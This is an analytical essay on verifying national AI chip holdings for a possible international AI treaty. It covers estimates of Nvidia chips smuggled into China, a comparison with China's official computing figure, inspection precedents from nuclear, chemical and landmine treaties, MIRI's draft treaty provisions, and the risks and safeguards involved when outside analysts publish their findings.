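Nvidia said in 2025 that it had found no evidence of diversion. On December 1, 2026, Huang told two House committees that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. By the end of the 11-hour interview, he had agreed that some Nvidia chips had reached China, according to the senior Democrat on one committee (Gioino, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, 2026). According to the Republicans' summary, he did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed. Nvidia's lawyer later said Megaspeed had raised no "red flags" during Nvidia's customer review, although Megaspeed had no revenue and its ownership was unclear (The Straits Times, *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review*, 2026).

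The customs records thus gave the public an estimate that the head of the company selling the chips could not provide. But two governments that can inspect buildings and demand documents have still not said publicly where the missing chips are.

### Chips that appear by name in public records

Trade and purchasing records can also show individual chips reaching China. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, published such a study in September, using Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers.

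For its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), C4ADS read Chinese purchasing contracts from July 1, 2025, to January 15, 2026. Universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips for 11.9 million renminbi ($1.7 million), or about $30,000 each. The chips were often part of large orders that covered many products and vendors, so an analyst who read only a contract's title or total price would have missed them. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and its defense industry.

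C4ADS used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth $13.4 million, or $268,000 on average. At $30,000 per chip, the average shipment held about nine chips, roughly one server's worth.

An earlier investigation by C4ADS and The New York Times shows how analysts find such a route. The two organizations reviewed more than 100,000 purchasing documents to identify restricted chips and the servers that contain them. They then found a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers from Taiwan labeled as containing restricted Nvidia chips. Trade records indicated that the company had also exported similar hardware. Neither record would be strong evidence alone, since Vietnam may import such servers and a Vietnamese company may export computers.

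At about $30,000 per chip, the purchases and shipments together come to only about 500 chips. C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate" the problem, because it covered about six months of contracts and counted only chips that the documents named. The count excludes restricted servers labeled as ordinary computer parts, so the method works best on people who have no reason to hide what they are trading. Selling these chips is legal in China, which may be why a Chinese university will name them in a contract.

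Costello (2026), an analyst at the data company WireScreen, studied more than 3,800 Chinese military and government purchasing records and traced a network of 374 companies. The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* points out that the records show suppliers agreeing to deliver chips but not the final delivery. Costello's claim that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping China's military is therefore too strong. Chinese officials also decide which of these records stay public.

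Such records can still be enough to challenge a specific statement. If China declared that a certain military university had no restricted chips, a signed contract for eight of them would be a good reason to ask for an explanation. The records are much less useful for checking a national total. Five hundred chips would be less than 0.05% of the total in a country with more than a million, and nobody knows what fraction of all smuggled chips they represent.

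### Two ways to estimate all smuggling

Epoch AI has tried to estimate that fraction. A smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain somewhere outside China, and someone in China has to obtain it, so the analysts made one estimate from known diversions and another from the Chinese resale market.

The diversion estimate draws on 12 alleged cases from 2024 and 2025 that together involved about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of this total. Megaspeed's missing chips come to about 111,000 H100e, assuming 80 percent of them were B200s. Another 141,000 H100e come from a case in which American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through a front company.

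The analysts then reduced these figures, because an allegation may be false and a diverted chip may never reach China. The Supermicro indictment explicitly places only $510 million of servers in China, but it also alleges most of the servers went there, so the analysts assumed that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of servers reached China. For Megaspeed, where there is no indictment, their range starts at zero.

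Finally, Epoch AI divided the result by its estimate of the share of all smuggling that has come to light. This detection rate affects the estimate more than anything else. The median rate is about 25 percent, and the median total from diversion is 530,000 H100e. Multiplying the two suggests that about 130,000 H100e remained after the reductions. The table shows what that amount would imply at other detection rates. The figures are approximate because Epoch AI ran a simulation with a range of values for each assumption instead of doing a single division.

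| Share of smuggling that has come to light | Implied total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 170,000 |
| 60% | 220,000 |
| 25% | 530,000 |
| 10% | 1,300,000 |

Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI's analysts based their estimate partly on estimated detection rates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). They thought drug smuggling was a worse comparison, because investigators who catch a chip smuggler can often trace the company's earlier sales. Their argument is reasonable, but it doesn't narrow the range much. Their main text gives a 90% interval of 10 to 80 percent, while a note gives 10 to 60 percent.

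The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Wall Street Journal reporters found more than 70 distributors in 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. The New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to have restricted chips. One seller told the newspaper that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000.

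From such reports, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying these ranges gives anywhere from under 8,000 to 1.8 million chips, but the simulation's range is narrower because both assumptions are unlikely to be at the same extreme at once. For the three months in 2025 when the United States blocked even the weaker H20, the analysts allowed for much larger sellers, since one reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips then. They also added chips that buyers obtained without a middleman. This method gave a median of 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

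Epoch AI's combined estimate is 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The top of the interval is about five and a half times the bottom, compared with roughly nine times for diversion alone and ten for resale. Averaging two estimates narrows the range this much only if their errors are unrelated, but these two use some of the same press reports and include five of the same small cases. Epoch AI also cannot tell how many of the chips that the Financial Times found on sale in China came through the Supermicro scheme. The true uncertainty is therefore probably somewhat wider.

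Other estimates are similar but, like those of China's warheads, they aren't independent of one another. The think tank CNAS estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% interval of 20,000 to 800,000. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, started from that figure and reached 452,000 H100 equivalents through 2025. Epoch AI based its resale estimate on CNAS's method.

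A single new case can also change the result. ChinaTalk's simulation gave a median of 240,000 H100e for 2025 before the Supermicro indictment and 312,000 after it, an increase of 30 percent. The estimate rose because the indictment revealed smuggling that had already happened.

### A test on China's official figure

China publishes a figure for its national AI computing capacity, so outsiders can test how well they could check a declared total. A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article cites a speech on a Chinese government website that puts the capacity at 1,590,000 PFLOPS at the end of 2025. One PFLOPS is a thousand trillion calculations per second.

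Comparing the official figure with estimates in H100e requires knowing the precision of the calculations, because AI chips work faster with shorter, less precise numbers. An H100 has a peak speed of nearly 2 PFLOPS with 8-bit numbers and half that, 0.989 PFLOPS, with 16-bit numbers. If the official figure is for 16-bit calculations, dividing it by 0.989 gives the equivalent of about 1,608,000 H100s. Most other AI chips also work twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so the total is about 1.6 million H100e at either precision.

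ChinaTalk made its estimate by adding up the chips China had obtained from each source. It based legal imports mainly on Epoch AI's estimates of sales by Nvidia and AMD, another American chipmaker. The largest item was about 1.5 million of Nvidia's weak H20s, equal to only 224,000 H100e. The figures for domestic chips came from company reports and other estimates, and Huawei made more than three-quarters of the total domestic capacity. The last column of the table shows how far each estimate is above the bottom of its interval.

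| Chips inside China | Estimate (H100e) | 90% interval | Distance to bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 65,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | 258,500 |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | 344,000 |
| Total | 1,816,000 | about 1.4 to 2.7 million | about 435,000 |
| Official figure, if 16-bit | 1,608,000 | not given | |

The interval for the total, which is not ChinaTalk's, assumes that the three errors are unrelated, so they can be combined roughly by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. In thousands of H100e, the distance from the estimate to the bottom of the interval is √(65² + 258.5² + 344²), or about 435. If all three estimates were wrong in the same direction, the total could be from 1.1 to 3 million H100e.

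The official figure is about 208,000 H100e below ChinaTalk's total. The two would agree if smugglers brought in 244,000 H100e instead of 452,000, and 244,000 is well within the interval for smuggling, so the gap is no evidence that the official figure leaves anything out. With Epoch AI's higher smuggling estimate, the gap doubles to 416,000. For an error in one estimate to close this larger gap alone, smuggling would have to be slightly below the bottom of Epoch AI's interval, or Chinese production below the bottom of its own. Smaller errors in both estimates could also close it, for example if each were 208,000 too high.

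### How large an omission would stand out

If China had declared the official figure under a treaty, outsiders could have called the total incomplete with some confidence only if it was below the bottom of their own interval, about 1.38 million H100e. If China had 1,816,000 H100e, as ChinaTalk estimates, it could leave out 435,000 of them, or 24 percent, before its declaration fell that low. That equals about 174,000 B200s, or more than 40 percent of the estimated capacity of Stargate Abilene.

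Better data on Chinese chip production would help analysts detect omissions more than better data on smuggling would. Even if analysts knew exactly how many chips smugglers had brought in, an omission would have to exceed 350,000 H100e to stand out, because Chinese production would still be uncertain. Knowing Chinese production exactly would lower the threshold to about 267,000. A challenge to a declaration depends on the minimum number of chips that must exist, and the estimate of Chinese production adds more error to that minimum than the estimate of smuggling does.

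Smuggling matters more for how much compute could exist unnoticed. ChinaTalk's interval extends to about 2.7 million H100e, so China could have declared 1.6 million and hidden another 1.1 million, more than all of Abilene, without contradicting the estimate. ChinaTalk says the answer is "unknowable for any tight ranges".

A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on the computing power that Chinese AI models need, was close to the first when both included rented chips abroad. The two authors worked separately and compared notes only afterward, so this agreement is stronger evidence than the agreement between the smuggling estimates. It still doesn't show how many of the chips are in China.

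### What the official figure might count

The official figure looks roughly complete if it is for 16-bit calculations, as the comparison assumes. If it is for 8-bit calculations, it equals only about 800,000 H100e, and China would appear to have left out more than half of its chips. It can't be for ordinary 32-bit calculations, because an H100 reaches only about 0.067 PFLOPS at that precision. The figure would then equal some 24 million H100s, more than the 20 million H100e that Epoch AI had estimated for the whole world. A treaty would therefore have to define the precision used in declarations.

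It is also unclear which chips the officials counted. ChinaTalk added up chips that China had bought or made, without subtracting any that had failed since. Officials may have counted only working chips in registered data centers, leaving out chips in storage, at small companies or in military facilities. That would lower the official number without any dishonesty. Other choices, such as including ordinary graphics cards or data centers still under construction, would raise it.

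It is unclear whether the official figure includes smuggled chips. Legal imports and Chinese production come to 1,364,000 H100e, about 244,000 less than the official figure. The difference could be smuggled chips that data centers reported to the government, since owning them breaks no Chinese law. It could also come from an error in the estimate of Chinese production, which depends on how Huawei's chips compare with Nvidia's. ChinaTalk notes that Chinese chips may not perform as well as their makers say.

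ChinaTalk counts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad separately from chips inside China. It estimates the rented chips at 1,026,000 H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million, and including them brings its total to about 2.8 million. It asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their capacity serves Chinese firms, and none would say. At the December 2026 Senate hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, complained that Chinese developers were using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. A treaty would have to specify which country declares a chip that a Singaporean company owns, keeps in Malaysia and rents to Alibaba. Otherwise, the world total could include the chip twice or omit it.

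No treaty obliges China to explain or correct its official statistic. Officials who publish such figures usually want to show progress, as Khazna did at Ajman, but a treaty limit would give them a reason to understate. A figure that looks roughly right now therefore doesn't show whether officials would report honestly under a treaty.

A declaration that listed chips by model and source would be easier to check than one national total. Outsiders could compare the legal imports on the list with sales by a few foreign companies that publish accounts, and an omission of about 65,000 H100e would be large enough to notice. To hide chips, a government would have to leave out smuggled or Chinese-made ones, for which outsiders have much weaker records.

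## How a public finding could become a formal challenge

An outside analyst can publish evidence that a declaration leaves something out, but only a government or a treaty body can require the declarer to respond. Treaties differ in how easily such evidence can reach somebody with that power, and so do the proposals for AI.

### Nuclear inspectors and outside tips

The IAEA can use almost any kind of evidence. Its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) lists scientific papers, patents, trade data and satellite images among the agency's public sources. In 2014 the agency had contracts with about 20 commercial image suppliers and also used free maps from Google, Microsoft and the Russian company Yandex. It accepts tips about a country from organizations, individuals and other governments, so an analyst who finds a suspicious site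 can send in the evidence.

Agency staff then judge the source and the technical details. If they think the tip is credible, they always take it up with the accused state first, and they may later ask for a written explanation or send inspectors. Some past tips have proved accurate and others have not been credible. The analyst has no part in this process and, because the agency keeps it confidential, may never learn whether anyone followed up the tip.

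Some governments dislike the IAEA's use of information from third parties. Hibbs (2014) describes in *IAEA Safeguards Development and Russia's National Interest* how Russia began asking in 2012 whether such tips would bias the agency's conclusions. Russian diplomats knew that many of the senior staff behind the IAEA's new methods had come from laboratories and agencies linked to the US government. In October 2014, Russia warned again that states could mislead the IAEA with self-interested information.

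Russia had supplied such information itself. In the early 1990s it told the agency about South Africa's nuclear weapons work. In 2002 it provided evidence that supported the agency's doubts about the U.S.-backed claim that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons program. The Iraq case is a good argument for accepting tips from many sources, because a second government's information helped the agency test a false accusation.

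Russia's objection is weaker against images that anyone can buy than against secret intelligence. But some critics reject outside information altogether. A later statement about Iran, posted by Iran Watch, calls information from third parties "not a reliable source and basis for conclusions by the IAEA". The IAEA's definition of third parties includes research groups as well as governments.

Russian and American experts suggested a milder remedy in *The Future of IAEA Safeguards* (2020), a report produced by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, with a research center in Moscow. Some of them thought the IAEA might adopt a standard protocol for receiving outside information. They also noted that the agency may use such information to plan its work but must base its conclusions on its own findings. The Natanz case followed this pattern, since the images raised a question that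 inspectors then answered.

### An inspection right that nobody has used

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a stronger right on paper. Any member may demand a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not, in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote within 12 hours to stop it.

Only governments can make a formal challenge. The head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, reminded members in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) that the organisation's staff "cannot initiate any investigation". Even with perfect evidence, an outside analyst would still have to persuade a government to act on it.

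No government had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, 28 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Members have instead asked the organization for other kinds of missions, including in Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

Syria is an extreme example of this reluctance. It joined the convention in 2013 and declared a stockpile, but the organization's inspectors doubted for years that the declaration was complete. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, inspectors visited four undeclared sites in August 2025 that might have belonged to the weapons program. Samples from an earlier visit showed traces of nerve agents. The head of the organization spoke of 12 years of "obstruction and deception". *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against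 Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have demanded a challenge inspection in April 2018 instead of bombing Syrian sites.

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, conclude that challenge inspections go unused when the accused government has a powerful ally, as Syria had in Russia. An accusing government also risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, since the accused can then claim to be innocent. Good public evidence reduces the risk of embarrassment but does little about the problem of powerful allies.

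### Campaigners who check a treaty

The 1997 treaty that bans antipersonnel landmines has no inspectorate. Its members report each year on the mines they hold and the land they have cleared. In 1998 the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a network of campaign groups, set up the Landmine Monitor to check whether governments were keeping their promises. The Monitor has published a report every year since 1999, using official declarations, news reports and its own researchers. It invites governments to send corrections, and several governments help pay for it.

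The Monitor has influence but no legal powers. Campaigners can attend the treaty's meetings as observers, but only a member state can formally ask another to explain itself.

Public evidence has sometimes been enough to get a government to admit a violation. In 2013, journalists and Human Rights Watch, a member of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, reported that Yemeni troops had laid mines near the capital in 2011. That November, Yemen's government admitted a violation of the Mine Ban Treaty. But the president whose troops had laid the mines had left office in 2012, so the new government was admitting its predecessor's violation. China was similarly able to blame others for the CFC-11 emissions, in its case private factories.

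Mines also injure people, and survivors can tell researchers where it happened. A hidden data center doesn't create witnesses in this way, although its builders and suppliers know about it. The Monitor is therefore a better model for how campaigners can work alongside a treaty than for how they could find undeclared chips.

### What draft AI agreements would allow

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, wants governments to halt the development of AI that is much smarter than people. Two of its leaders wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the book's website has a draft treaty. Article X of the draft covers information and inspections.

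The treaty would create an agency, the ISIA, with a division to collect information. The division's main sources would include member governments' intelligence and individuals who report violations, such as concealed chips or undeclared data centers. The agency's Executive Council could approve a challenge inspection at a member's request or based on the division's own analysis. The second route would help outsiders most, because their evidence could lead to an inspection without any government making the accusation.

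Once the agency called an inspection, the host country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. During that time officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. The table compares these rules with those of existing treaties, including the nuclear test ban, which is not yet in force.

| Agreement | Who can start an inspection | Vote | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | Agency staff | None for ordinary follow-up | Send in evidence |
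| Chemical Weapons Convention | A member state | 31 of 41 council members can stop it | Persuade a member state |
| Nuclear test ban | A member state | 30 of 51 council members must approve | Persuade a member state |
| Landmine ban | A member state | Majority of members voting at a meeting | Publish, observe meetings |
| MIRI's draft AI treaty | A member state or the agency's analysts | Majority of the council must approve | Send in evidence |

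An accused country would have more ways to resist an inspection under MIRI's draft than under the chemical treaty. A majority would have to approve each inspection, and the inspected country would have to approve the inspectors, although the agency would keep lists of approved people to avoid delay. MIRI's longer version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would make the United States and China the first members of its Executive Council. If they were the only members and both could vote, a majority would require both, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory.

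Scher and colleagues list open-source intelligence as one way to locate chips, along with supply chain records, power monitoring and whistleblowers. In their plan, intelligence and police agencies would do this work. Independent researchers could do only a little of it, because the plan would ban any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. By the most optimistic estimate, the smallest group that satellites can reliably detect is about 10,000 H100-equivalents, 625 times that limit.

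In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) favor tracking chips through the supply chain over searching for secret data centers. They argue this partly because developers are learning to train a model across many sites, so a violator may not need a large data center. If Scher and Thiergart are right, outsiders who study customs records may have more to offer an AI agreement than those who study images.

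Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a monitoring network that would track power grids, chip exports and the use of cloud computing. Unusual readings would trigger a challenge automatically, so governments would not have to accuse one another. Outsiders could notice some of the same anomalies in public trade data, but inspections under the plan would be either routine or triggered by the network's own readings or a member state's request.

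None of these provisions would entitle an outside analyst to a decision. The Aarhus Convention, a mostly European treaty on public access to environmental information, does give outsiders such a right. Any person or campaign group can complain that a country is breaking the treaty, and a committee of independent experts asks the country to respond and then publishes its findings. An AI agency could adopt a similar procedure, though it would have to screen out weak complaints and those from groups acting for a rival government. Governments would also be far more reluctant to accept such a procedure where military secrets are involved.

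### What would protect a private analyst

Many arms control treaties forbid members to interfere with one another's national technical means, such as spy satellites. In a dataset of 33 treaties compiled at Uppsala University in Sweden, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found 10 clauses against interference and 7 against hiding things from such satellites, all in treaties between two parties. But the nuclear test ban and the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which have many members, also forbid interference. All of these clauses protect equipment that governments use, not private researchers.

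MIRI's draft has the same limit. Members would promise not to interfere with each other's national technical means or deliberately hide things from them. This would help outsiders indirectly, since a site that a spy satellite can see is usually visible to a commercial one. But the clause would not stop a government from asking its own companies to withhold their images, as the US government asked Planet to do in 2026. A government could perhaps argue that the commercial images it buys are part of its national technical means, which might protect the satellite but would not protect a researcher who uses the same images.

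The draft's most useful protection is its whistleblower clause, which covers researchers and suppliers, among others. It forbids members to dismiss, prosecute or imprison them or cancel their visas, and it requires members to offer them asylum. An analyst who sent the agency a credible finding in good faith would probably qualify. One who only published it might not, because the clause covers people who give information to the agency or a member government. This gap matters because publishing can also bring retaliation. China sanctioned Adrian Zenz after he published his research on the camps in Xinjiang.

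A treaty could go further by protecting the data analysts use. Members could promise not to order or ask companies to withhold images of sites covered by the treaty for more than, say, 14 days. They could also promise to keep customs and purchasing records open. These promises would help analysts in every country, whereas protection from retaliation helps only those a government has already noticed. No existing arms control treaty seems to include either promise.

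### The costs of publishing

When analysts publish a finding, the accused learns how it was detected. In December 1995 the American ambassador showed Indian officials a satellite photograph of preparations for a nuclear test, and India put off the test. When India prepared again in 1998, its engineers did much of the work at night and returned heavy equipment to the same place each morning. American intelligence missed the preparations, and India tested its bombs that May.

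The same case shows that disclosure can delay a test, since India's came more than two years late. India could hide its secret by changing its habits, but a builder of silos or large data centers has fewer ways to adapt, because a new silo still needs a deep hole and a new data center still needs a great deal of cooling.

An accused state may also remove the evidence before inspectors arrive. In early 2012 the IAEA asked to visit a building at Parchin, an Iranian military base. Over the following months, commercial images showed Iran demolishing nearby structures and scraping away soil. The agency did not receive samples from the site until September 2015. Iran already knew from the request which place interested the agency, so the main problem was the delay in getting access. The public images at least recorded the clean-up.

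MIRI's 24-hour limit would shorten that delay, but the 24 hours would start only when the agency called an inspection. If an analyst published in January and the council voted in March, the owner would have two months to move the chips. Software security researchers commonly tell a company about a flaw privately and publish after a fixed period, often 90 days. An analyst could likewise give a treaty body the full evidence first and set a date for publication. The body could then inspect before the accused knew about the finding, and the deadline would make the finding harder to suppress.

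Analysts could also avoid warning the accused by publishing their conclusion and keeping the method secret, but then nobody else could check their work.

The harm from false alarms is easier to measure. Article X would allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, unless the council changed the limit. In the earlier invented example, analysts flagged 280 buildings, of which 100 were undeclared data centers. Inspecting 20 of the flagged buildings at random would waste 13 visits but find about seven of the data centers, which would be a good result because a single find is enough.

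The result would be very different if real violations were rare. If analysts flagged 2,000 ordinary buildings and 10 undeclared data centers, a year's 20 inspections would have only about a 10 percent chance of finding at least one of the data centers. Inspectors would probably lose patience with the analysts, and the accused could point to a series of inspections that found nothing. Because inspections are capped, somebody would have to rank the leads. Analysts could do some of this themselves by publishing only findings supported by two independent kinds of evidence.

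A state could also exploit the cap by building decoys. Suppose it has 2 hidden data centers and fits out 40 empty halls to look just like them. Inspectors who visit 20 of the 42 sites have a 27 percent chance of missing both real ones. Without the decoys, they would visit both. Decoys need no chips, the most expensive part of an AI data center, but they would look cold in thermal images unless the owner also paid to run heaters.

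Forged satellite images are easier to detect than decoys because analysts can compare them with other companies' images. A decoy is a physical object, so it will appear in every company's images.

### Designs that both sides might accept

Having people from rival countries examine the same evidence is one way to answer the charge that analysts belong to one side. Scientists did something like this during the Cold War. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American campaign group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place earthquake sensors near both countries' nuclear test sites. American scientists were soon running stations in Kazakhstan. In 1989, scientists from both countries tested radiation detectors on a Soviet cruiser that carried a nuclear-armed missile. Both projects needed Moscow's permission, and Moscow gave it when it wanted to show that a test ban and deeper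 arms cuts could be verified.

Governments have also shared images under the Open Skies Treaty, which took effect in 2002. Members flew unarmed planes over one another's territory and photographed it. Experts from the observed country could check the cameras beforehand and join the flight, and every member could obtain copies of the pictures. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021, so even an arrangement that both sides have accepted for years may not survive a political quarrel.

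The Russian and American experts whom NTI brought together wrote four joint papers in 2019 and 2020. The organizers found that the experts often agreed, and that their disagreements did not always follow national lines. One coauthor was Grigory Berdennikov, the ambassador who had presented Russia's criticisms in 2014. His group's paper said the IAEA should analyze any relevant information and be ready to defend its use of that information to its board.

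The project seems to have had little effect on Russian policy. Mikhail Kondratenkov of the Russian Foreign Ministry attended some of the meetings as an observer, but a few years later he said in *Statement by the Representative of the Russian Federation Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov* that the reform of IAEA inspections still caused Russia "serious concerns". He did not mention open sources in particular.

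These experts discussed how inspectors should use evidence but did not examine satellite images together. No group of American and Chinese analysts appears to have published a joint count of chips or data centers in both countries from the same images. Declared sites would be the safest place to start, since neither team would be exposing a secret. If the two teams disagreed about a site, they would learn how much of the dispute came from the images and how much from their assumptions. A Chinese member might still risk prosecution under the anti-espionage law, so the governments would probably have to approve the project.

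Buying images from suppliers in several countries is easier, and the IAEA already uses many suppliers. If sanctions stop an American team from buying Chinese images of a contested site, a partner in a third country could order them and publish the comparison.

Analysts could also set their methods in advance, as medical researchers do when they register a trial before collecting results. They would announce which areas they planned to search, which images they would use, and what would count as a data center. This would make it harder for them to overinterpret the evidence after seeing an interesting building. The IAEA adopted fixed criteria for its inspections in 1991 and gave them to its members. Among outside analysts who search for weapons sites or data centers, the idea seems to be only a proposal.

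Error rates are harder to establish. The IAEA's target is a 90, 50 or 20 percent chance of detecting diverted nuclear material at a declared site, depending on the material and the purpose of the inspection. For undeclared activities, it describes the required effort only in general terms, and the Russian and American experts asked it to set measurable targets for these too. So even a large inspectorate has no published figure for how well it checks that declarations are complete.

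Chemical weapons inspectors offer a model for testing analysts. They send samples only to laboratories they have designated, and they update the list after each round of proficiency tests. A treaty body could similarly test research groups by giving them images of buildings whose contents it already knew. A group that examined 59 ordinary buildings without a false alarm could say with 95 percent confidence that its false alarm rate on such buildings was below 5 percent. To show a rate below 1 percent with the same confidence, it would have to examine 299 without a false alarm. Nobody seems to run such a test for outside analysts. The test would measure false alarms better than missed sites, because a state hiding a data center would try to make it look unlike the examples in the test.

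A right of reply before publication is already common. Newspapers routinely ask for comment, and the IAEA always approaches the accused state first. But advance notice also gives the accused time to remove evidence. Analysts could reduce this risk by buying images of the site before making contact and ordering more for the days after. They could then allow a week for an answer and publish it alongside their finding. In the Hasakah case, a few questions to the company that ran the Syrian cotton mill might have cleared the mill before the suspicion became public.
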